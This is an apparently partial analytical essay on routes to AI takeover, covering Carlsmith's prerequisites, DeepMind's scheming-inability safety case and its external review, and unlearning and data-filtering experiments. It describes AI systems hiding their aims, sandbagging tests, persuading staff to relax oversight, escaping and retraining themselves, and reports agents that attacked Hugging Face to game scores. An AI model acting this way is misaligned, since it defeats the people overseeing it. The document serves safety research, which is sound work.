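An AI that settled on Mars and ignored the Earth would have escaped human control without taking over. The route becomes a takeover only if the AI later uses its independent industry to overpower people. The route is a hard case for the bottleneck view because the AI ends its dependence on human industry without having to break through any guard. People supply the parts, launch the rockets and may be glad of the results.

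Waiting also carries risks for the AI. If it cooperates for decades, people have decades to discover its aim. If they had an independent 5% chance each year of finding and correcting the aim, the chance that it would survive for 50 years would be less than 8%. The developer would also normally replace the AI with newer models long before then, so the AI would have to pass the aim on to every successor.

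Defenders could use this period as well. Potapov suggests that people could keep providing critical supplies only if the AI accepts constraints at each stage. Precision parts would then be a chokepoint, but only until the AI could make them itself. Before then, defenders would have to decide how much independence to allow it.

The same strategy might not require space travel. An AI could wait while companies on Earth built automated mines, power stations and robot factories for ordinary commercial reasons. People could reach those sites more easily than a factory on Mars, but each new site would make the AI less dependent on human workers.

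## Whether every route needs the same motives and abilities in the AI

An AI that waited decades for people to build its factories would need patience, a lasting aim and the ability to hide that aim. Unlike chips, money and workers, these are features of the AI itself. If every takeover required the same motive or ability, a developer could check for it before anyone used the model, regardless of where the AI might run or how it might pay for servers.

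### Carlsmith's prerequisites

Carlsmith describes the agency, motivation and incentives an AI would need in order to seek power deliberately and rationally.

| Kind | Prerequisite | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Ability to plan | The AI can search for ways to reach an outcome, compare them and carry one out |
| Agency | Behaviour driven by planning | Its plans determine what it actually does |
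| Agency | Coherence | It does not later abandon or undermine its plan |
| Agency | Takeover among the options | It knows enough about the world to consider taking over |
| Motivation | Concern with outcomes | It cares, at least in part, about what happens in the world |
| Motivation | Long enough time horizon | It cares about a future distant enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful |
| Incentive | Takeover is the best option | It prefers its best takeover plan to its best alternative |

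Carlsmith thinks AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation. He expects future agents to meet them, or something close to them, because people want AI systems that can plan and get results. The time horizon is harder to judge. An AI that helps a company grow over five years needs a fairly long time horizon, but many useful tasks take minutes or hours. He is least sure that the incentives would favour takeover.

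These are close to being bottlenecks for an AI that sets out to take over. But a takeover is an outcome, and it might happen even if no AI set out to cause it.

### Takeovers that lack a prerequisite

In Sotala's scenario of a gradual transfer of power, none of the AI systems has to consider a takeover, and each might care only about its current task.

Carlsmith allows that a takeover might start with AIs that want only a little more freedom or a few more resources, but he expects them to aim at takeover directly at some point. That is plausible if people try to take power back and the AIs have to stop them, but less so if people have forgotten how to do the work and never seriously try to regain power.

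Several AIs could also disempower people without coordinating. Carlsmith describes a world that relies on powerful AIs to keep one another in check. If each AI stopped taking instructions and pursued its own aims, humans might lose control.

People can supply some of what an AI lacks. A model that only answers questions cannot act on its own, but a general who follows its advice can act for it. If the general also does the planning, the model needs even less agency. The result would usually be a human coup. It would count as an AI takeover only if the model's own unintended aims ended up in control.

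How far ahead the AI must care about outcomes depends on the route. The fast catastrophes in Luuk's model take at most a couple of weeks, while Potapov's industrial base in space might take a century. A developer that kept its AI from caring about the distant future would therefore rule out the slow planned routes first. The developer might fail, because training can accidentally make an AI care about the distant future. For example, Carlsmith suggests that an AI trained to be harmless might try to minimise harm in the far future.

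An AI might also attempt a takeover even when that is not its best option. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that the AI judges its chances fairly well, but an overconfident AI could misjudge them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to raise test scores, but the scores did not improve. An AI that overestimated its chances of taking over would probably fail, but it might succeed by luck or do a lot of damage before failing.

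### How the number of routes affects the motive

Carlsmith compares an AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover to an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present situation, what she could do with the money, how much she objects to stealing, how likely she is to succeed and how bad it would be to get caught.

The classic argument for AI risk assumes a superintelligence that could take over in a great many ways. This choice would be easy for such an AI, because it would have almost no chance of failing and could probably find a route that avoided anything its training had made it unwilling to do. An AI with only a few routes might find that all of them required something it was unwilling to do.

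Suppose that an AI values its best alternative to takeover at 80 units, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It has two routes, each with an 85% chance of success, but one requires it to deceive people, which it dislikes enough to subtract 10 units from that route's value. The route without deception is worth 85 to the AI and the other is worth 75. It will choose the first, but if defenders close that route, it will prefer not to try. If its best alternative were worth only 70, it would respond to the closure by switching to deception, and the chance of a successful takeover would still be 85%.

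Whether routes are interchangeable for an AI thus depends partly on what it wants. In this example, both routes are equally likely to work, but the AI that is more satisfied with its situation does not treat them as interchangeable.

Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping an AI's motivations and its options, and thinks researchers have paid too little attention to combining the two. Societies reduce crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Similarly, a modest aversion to deception might be enough to restrain an AI with only a few risky routes to takeover, but it would protect much less against an AI with many easy ones.

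Developers have some evidence about motives, but it is hard to interpret. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with an auditor designed to probe them harder. The tests looked for sabotage, which is far less than a takeover attempt. The models also sometimes recognised they were being tested, which usually made them behave better, so the results may understate how often they would misbehave outside tests.

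### DeepMind's argument from two abilities

A developer that is unsure of its model's goals can instead argue that the model cannot do serious harm. Google DeepMind made this argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a 2025 safety case by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The case concerns "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. It is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned, whereas Anthropic's reports rely partly on evidence about a model's goals.

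The case has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Situational awareness is an AI's ability to discover and use relevant facts about its circumstances, such as where it is running and who is watching. Stealth is its ability to act without being noticed by the people or systems that oversee it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats the first premise and names the three threats it covers: sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions.

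If the first premise is true and there are two bottlenecks, a model that lacks either ability cannot cause severe harm by these means, however capable it is otherwise. Google DeepMind sets its other danger thresholds in a similar way. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then defining each critical level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause it. If this process misses a path, the levels may not cover it.

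DeepMind's argument depends heavily on the claim that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its tests are wrong about stealth and an independent 10% chance that they are wrong about awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, the argument fails only if both results are wrong, which has a 1% chance. If either ability were enough by itself, the chance of failure would be 19%. The two errors might also have a common cause, since a model that deliberately did badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could hide both abilities at once.

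### What the external review found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, examines this argument. Six reviewers, who had little contact with DeepMind, each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They set out to show that the system was not safe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

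They also analyzed routes themselves. On some, a model weakens safeguards that would have constrained a later, more capable model. It might do so on purpose, or people might come to rely on it so much that they stop understanding their own systems. On other routes, a model causes severe harm itself, either because it is misaligned or because an employee has mistakenly given it too much access.

The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not established the first premise. DeepMind cited expert consensus that an AI needs basic situational awareness, but the reviewers found that its sources showed only that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One source also discussed alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

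DeepMind based its claim about stealth on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. This assumes that oversight has worked well on people, that companies will watch AI agents as closely, and that AI agents resemble people in the ways that matter. DeepMind acknowledged that an AI might act faster than people can follow, and that economic pressure might lead companies to watch it less closely.

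The reviewers also argued that a model could cause severe harm with only one of the two abilities. A model without situational awareness might get the facts it needs from its instructions or from documents an employee shares with it. A model without stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or act openly if people approved of its actions. They therefore advised DeepMind to show that its model lacked both abilities.

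The point about acting openly matters most for takeover. An AI adviser whose recommendations everyone follows doesn't need to hide its actions. It might still have to hide its aims, but not if people handed over power without asking what they were. So although many takeover routes involve a high level of stealth, it is not a bottleneck.

### The two accidents

The reviewers gave two main counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more, though the article they cite gives "up to £2.3bn". In the other case, faulty software at Knight Capital, the trading firm in Sotala's example, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The reviewers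 put the firm's loss at more than $460 million, slightly above the figure Sotala uses.

DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so only the CrowdStrike case meets their definition.

Both cases were accidents, so they cannot show how much stealth a model would need to secretly pursue its own aims, which is the kind of model DeepMind's argument is about. But the safety case's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the reasoning behind that broad claim, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that DeepMind seems to have intended.

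It is still some evidence against the narrower claim. If a mistaken change can get through a company's checks and do billions of dollars of damage, a deliberate change that looked like a mistake might get through too. Whoever made it would need some stealth, but perhaps less than the most skilled humans have. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, a French bank that lost billions of euros after a trader hid unauthorised bets. The trader acted deliberately and the loss was well above their threshold, so this may be a better counterexample than either of the accidents, even though he did have to conceal his bets.

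None of the three resembles a takeover, because nobody gained lasting power over society and the damage did not prevent people from regaining control. A takeover by a hidden AI would need many successful steps, and people would have a chance to notice each one. An AI with an independent 98% chance of escaping notice each time it acted would probably get away with one harmful act, but its chance of getting away with 50 in a row would be about 36%. The premise that an AI needs excellent stealth is therefore more plausible for a secret takeover than for a single disaster.

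### Whether Gemini lacked the abilities

For the second premise, DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. The reviewers counted only about three distinct awareness tests, because nine of the 11 measured whether a model noticed that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. They also found that only two of the stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. Another measured whether a model could influence a person's decision, which is as much a test of persuasion as of stealth.

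The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities in the tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. The evidence about real use was weak partly because the tests mainly examined the model by itself. A company would use it with tools, stored memories and information about its surroundings, which might supply some of the awareness the model lacked.

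The safety case was also meant to cover only Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Developers cannot expect such results to last, because the safety case depends on models lacking some abilities that developers are working to improve. Awareness of its circumstances makes a model a better assistant, and good planning helps it with both ordinary work and stealth.

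DeepMind has since chosen a lower threshold. Its framework of April 2026, published ten days before the review, includes a level for models whose awareness and stealth are great enough that DeepMind cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Stealth here means the ability to get around "basic" oversight, with no mention of the most skilled humans. When a model reaches this level, DeepMind will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including the risk from use inside the company. This is more cautious than the original premise because DeepMind starts looking for danger at a lower level of ability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the definition is vague and that it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

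### Abilities that many routes share

The review also suggests that different routes might all require the ability to write and modify code. The reviewers consider this ability necessary in every version they studied of the route where a misaligned model directly causes severe harm, but they do not say this about all of their other routes.

| Route to severe harm | Abilities the reviewers consider necessary |
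|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safeguards in software | Writing code; probably situational awareness |
| People rely on AI until they lose understanding of their systems | Agency |
| A misaligned model causes the harm directly | Writing and modifying code |
| An employee gives a model too much access during a test | Cybersecurity; long-term planning |
| An employee gives a coding assistant too much access | Writing and modifying code |
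| An employee gives a model too much access to search for software flaws | Cybersecurity; writing and modifying code |

No single ability appears in every row of the table. On a literal reading, a developer would have to remove at least three abilities to block all six routes, for example coding, agency and cybersecurity.

Agency, the capacity to act autonomously, may be needed for more routes than the table shows. The reviewers list it only for over-reliance, but the other five routes also involve a model that acts on computer systems. If all six routes require agency, it is a bottleneck for this set, but not for takeover in general, because an AI that only gave advice could rely on people to act.

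Coding and agency are also among the main reasons companies buy AI. A model that could not write code would be of little use to a software company. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which would have to hire people to do that work without it. The reviewers expect all future models to have agency by design, because much of their value depends on it. A developer could make its models much safer by removing these abilities, but it would lose most of its customers to companies that kept them.

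Developers can still use shared abilities to judge when to be careful. If a model clearly cannot plan over long periods, its developer can rule out the routes that require long-term planning, at least until the next model. If it can, the developer can limit its permissions and watch it more closely. Google DeepMind takes roughly this approach to skill at AI research, which it describes as a risk factor for several pathways to severe harm. It calls for stronger security and other safeguards as models improve at research, but does not propose making them worse at it.

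Motives may be easier to give up than abilities. Carlsmith thinks people could get a lot of useful work from AIs that lack one of his prerequisites, such as AIs that care only about short-term results. A programmer's assistant has to write good code, but it doesn't need to care what happens next year. Motives are harder to check, because a developer can watch a model write code but can't directly observe how far ahead it cares.

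Narrow fields of knowledge such as virology are easier to withhold, since most customers never need them, but far fewer routes depend on them.

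## What happens when one route is closed

Keeping virology out of a model makes it much harder for the model to design a biological weapon. Whether this makes a takeover less likely depends on what the AI would do instead. Researchers have argued about that but have not measured it.

### The next-best route

Suppose an AI will make one attempt to take over, knows how likely each route is to work, and picks the best one. The risk of takeover is then the best route's chance of success, and closing that route lowers the risk by the difference between its chance and the next-best route's. If the best route has a 10% chance and the next best has an 8% chance, closing the best one lowers the risk only to 8%, because the AI switches to the other. If the next-best route had a 1% chance, the same closure would lower the risk from 10% to 1%.

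Closing any route except the best does nothing by itself here, unlike when an AI tries several independent routes at once and each closure lowers the risk a little. It may still be worth doing in combination with another closure. Closing only the 8% route leaves the risk at 10%, and closing only the 10% route lowers it to 8%, but closing both lowers it to 2%. A developer that judged each safeguard separately would conclude that one was useless and the other weak, although together they remove four-fifths of the risk.

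Once a guard on the best route has cut the AI's chance of success there from 10% to below 8%, the AI will switch to the route that offers 8%. Improving the guard further adds nothing until someone has dealt with that second route.

The result changes if the AI has something to lose. Under Carlsmith's incentive condition, an AI that does fairly well by cooperating has no reason to attempt a takeover with a poor chance of success. Suppose it acts only if its chance is above 9%. With all three routes open, its best chance is 10%, so it acts. Closing the best route lowers that chance to 8%, so it does not act, and a single closure removes the whole risk. If the threshold were 7%, the AI would still act after the closure. If it were 12%, the AI would not have acted even with all three routes open, so the closure would not reduce the risk.

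Nobody knows where an AI's threshold would lie, so the last column of the table assumes it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The risk is then the chance that the best open route clears the threshold, multiplied by the chance that the attempt works.

| Routes closed | AI that always acts | AI that acts only above 9% | Threshold unknown, 0–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 5% |
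| The 8% route | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| The 10% route | 8% | 0% | 3.2% |
| The 10% and 8% routes | 2% | 0% | 0.2% |

When the threshold is unknown, closing the best route reduces the AI's best chance of success by only 20% but reduces the risk by 36%, because the AI is both less likely to try and less likely to succeed if it tries.

However, an AI that holds back may only be waiting for better odds. If it expects them next year, because people will have given it more work or its successors will be more capable, closing the route has only delayed the attempt. The model also assumes that the AI knows which routes are open. If defenders close the 10% route without the AI finding out, it tries that route and fails, so the risk from that attempt is zero instead of 8%.

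### Roger's case for removing knowledge

Removing knowledge from an AI can close a route, or at least make it harder. Fabien Roger's *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) argues that this would probably lower the risk of takeover by early transformative AIs, meaning systems powerful enough to change the world but not vastly more intelligent than people. Roger distinguishes knowledge an AI would struggle to rediscover from knowledge it could work out again.

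| | Roger's examples | Why removal might help |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard to rediscover | Biology, especially virology; most facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory and where it stands geopolitically | The AI could not recover them by thinking, even if people could not read its reasoning |
| Feasible to work out with enough thinking | What a misaligned AI could do to gain power; known kinds of software vulnerability; known persuasion strategies | The AI would have to reason its way to them, and basic monitoring of its written reasoning could catch it |

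The distinction makes sense because people learned how particular viruses behave through experiments, and an AI can't work out the results by reasoning alone. It could think of pretending to be aligned without any experiments. Roger makes exceptions for AIs whose job requires the dangerous knowledge, such as those that look for software vulnerabilities to fix them.

His proposal covers more than one route. An AI that knows no biology would struggle to threaten people with a biological weapon. One that doesn't know what is happening outside the laboratory, or which countermeasures people have prepared, would struggle to plan any takeover. In the substitution model, if only the 10% route needs a biological weapon, removing the AI's knowledge of virology lowers the risk to 8%. If removing facts about the AI's situation halved its chances on every route, to 5%, 4% and 1%, the risk would fall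 to 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why knowledge that every plan needs is a better target than knowledge that only one plan needs.

Unfortunately, it is also harder to withhold, because an AI working inside a company can learn much of it from the documents it reads.

Roger also suggests teaching a model false facts, which would let defenders close a route without the AI knowing. If 90% of the vulnerabilities it knew were fake and it could not tell which, trying to exploit one would probably get it caught. If it needed two real ones in a row, it would have about a 1% chance of picking them. But a simple version that Roger and his co-author Aghyad Deeb tried did not work, and Roger warns that a model trained on falsehoods could mislead its users.

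He concedes that removing knowledge can't stop an AI from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose, or from rediscovering what was removed or reading it somewhere. He expects rediscovery to become easier as AIs improve, so he doesn't think removal would lower the risk from radically superintelligent systems.

### Hiding knowledge and removing it

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose something it knows. To test whether the knowledge was really gone, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost and checked whether it could answer questions about the rest. The facts were unrelated, so the model could improve on the rest only if it still held them. On four sets of questions, including one about invented people's birthdays, no technique came close to halving the model's accuracy after retraining. Roger concluded that unlearning was much closer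 to teaching a model to refuse than to removing what it knew.

One reader wondered whether the test was too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a gap that reveals what was removed, so that a little retraining would recover the rest of the facts. Roger replied that a misaligned model might also detect the gap and use it to answer when it chose to. The strict test is right for takeover, where the concern is an AI that is trying to recover the knowledge.

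Filtering keeps the knowledge out from the start by removing documents from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. They listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to put some flagged documents back in the final stage.

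The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless biology used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The unfiltered model got about half the questions right. The filtered models did much worse, and on a version with fewer clues to the answers they scored about as well as guessing. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the missing papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. EleutherAI, which led the work, reports in its plain-language account, *Deep Ignorance*, that the filtered models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one.

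In another test, the models answered 1,000 biology questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models scored close to chance without the passage, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. An AI agent that can search the web is in roughly the same position as a model given the passage. O'Brien and colleagues found that a separate technique, which disrupts a model's processing on forbidden subjects, stopped models from using the passage, but it failed when an attacker also retrained the model.

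Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance. But the unfiltered model was not far above chance, so the result is weak evidence about a model that knows enough to be dangerous.

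Choosing which text to remove was also difficult. The classifier that best recognised harmful text in a trial on artificial documents was too expensive to run on all the training data. The researchers therefore ran a cheaper classifier first and used the better one to check what it flagged. This two-step filter slightly raised the model's score on harmful questions instead of lowering it.

### Later experiments and the price of reversal

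*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering affects larger models more. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. To restore normal performance on medical text, they had to retrain the token-filtered model on 13 times as many tokens as a model that had unlearned the subject.

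In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences, and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The effect varied widely between virus families. Filtering seriously damaged predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but did almost no damage to predictions about the family that includes influenza. A filter can therefore appear effective when tested on a whole field, yet leave the most important part of it intact.

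The filter was also cheap to undo, since retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for about $80 of chip time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues had already accepted that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little. They suggested that good data was the real obstacle, since making the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000.

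For a misaligned AI, the price of retraining may matter less than access. A model that runs on its developer's servers can't normally retrain itself, so a filter that an outsider could undo for $80 might still work. An escaped copy that could rent chips could retrain itself, or it could leave its own weights alone and consult another model that still had the knowledge.

Developers may soon have an alternative to filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describe ways to gather knowledge of a field in one part of a model during training, so that the developer can delete that part or switch it off. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the 2025 method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. A company could give vaccine researchers a version with the virology part and everyone else a version without it,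 much as Roger proposed. But if the company kept the virology part, an AI that got hold of the complete weights could switch it back on.

These experiments measure what a model knows or can predict in one field. None of them tested what an AI does when it has a goal and several routes to it, and one route is closed. They can therefore help to estimate how much removing knowledge lowers the chance of success on a route that needs it, but not the chance of success on the next-best route. The gain from removal depends on both. Researchers could test substitution directly in a simulated company. They would give an agent a forbidden goal that it could reach by several routes, remove the knowledge that one route requires, and compare the fall in its overall success with the fall on that route alone.

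The experiments are also more informative about knowledge than about motives. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI could scheme or sabotage its overseers, which might make a model less able and less inclined to do so. The other results are consistent with an effect on ability, but an effect on inclination has less support, because O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from training data does not reliably make a model harder to turn toxic. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that only a few documents contain, but not for general tendencies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering likewise seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

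### Rebuilding what was removed

A model may not need the missing documents. Barez, Fu and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, and that a model could rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless pieces. For example, it might combine basic programming concepts into a way to break into a computer. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the harmless pieces too, which would make the model much less useful.

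They also describe route substitution on a small scale. A model that has lost one method of making a dangerous chemical might find another that starts from different materials, and the new method might be harder to detect. If so, closing the first route would have made things worse, since defenders would have been watching for the old method. Closing a route can also weaken defence, because a model that no longer understands security flaws can't help people find them and may write them into its own code.

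Barez and colleagues say these things could happen but don't measure how often they do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. There is some reason to think they can. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from scraps of it in a few of the English documents its developers had trained it on.

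The closest test of rebuilding is in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 classic algorithms, one at a time. They then gave each model a programming problem that it could solve fast enough only with the missing algorithm or an equally good one. The model could run code and received comments on its failed attempts.

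Without hints, there were nine of the 20 algorithms that none of the three models recovered. They did better on simple ones. One model reinvented Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding the shortest path through a network, in 55.5% of its attempts, but it never reinvented Strassen's method for multiplying grids of numbers in 128 attempts. When the researchers explained the steps in ordinary language, the same model succeeded with Strassen's method a quarter of the time, and two of the three models solved every problem at least once.

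This partly answers Barez and colleagues, because it shows that a model does not automatically recover everything that its remaining knowledge implies. The models may be even worse at rebuilding lost knowledge than this suggests, since some of the original knowledge probably survived the unlearning. But these models are far smaller than any that might threaten a takeover, and larger ones would probably recover more. The step-by-step hints also had a large effect, so one helpful person or one leaked document could undo much of the protection.

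Algorithms are among the easier things to rediscover in one respect, because a model can check an idea in seconds by running the code. Rediscovering virology would require a laboratory, and in Luuk's simulation physical tests delay even a superintelligent agent. This supports Roger's view that virology is hard to rediscover, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where tests are quick.

Rebuilding matters more when the AI's other routes are worse. Suppose removing some knowledge would close the 10% route completely if the AI couldn't rebuild it, but the AI can rebuild enough to have a 6% chance of success there. If another route offers 8%, the AI will take that one, and the rebuilding makes no difference. If the best alternative offers only 1%, rebuilding raises the risk from 1% to 6%. Thorough removal is therefore most useful when there is no other good route. A human amateur who wants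 a biological weapon may have no other good route, which is one reason filtering could do more against misuse than against takeover.

### What people do when a route closes

Because data on AI are lacking, the best measurements of substitution come from studies of terrorism and crime. In January 1973, US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined the results in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors did nothing to prevent, increased. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell and assassinations rose. An evaluation that counted only hijackings or only embassy attacks would have overstated the benefit.

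Ordinary crime shows less substitution. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder, such as better locks or lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or method. Crime had moved in 26% of the observations, and in 27% it also fell where the measure did not apply. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to other places was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

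The substitution model offers one explanation for the difference. Many thieves steal only when it is easy, so once the easy option is closed, the remaining options fall below their threshold for acting. A terrorist group with a lasting political aim has a lower threshold, so it looks for another way. By this reasoning, an AI that breaks rules only when that helps it finish a task might behave more like the thief, and an AI with a lasting aim of its own might behave more like the terrorist group.

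The analogy with crime and terrorism fails in several ways, some of which favour the AI and some its developer. A person needs time and contacts to learn a new kind of crime, whereas an AI may already have the skills for many routes and can set copies to explore them in parallel. Thieves may also avoid unprotected places because they are unsure how far a security measure reaches, while a capable AI might find out exactly. But catching one member of a terrorist group rarely leads to catching the rest, whereas a developer that catches its model in one attempt can switch off every copy it controls. Displacement would also be harder to measure for AI, because an AI might attempt a takeover only once, while criminologists can count thousands of offences before and after a change. Even those counts miss crimes that moved to places the researchers didn't check.

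The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to an observation of how AI systems respond when a route is closed, though it was not designed as an experiment. It began with agents that had been given impossible tasks and so had no permitted way to get a good score. They found a route that their developer had not thought to guard.
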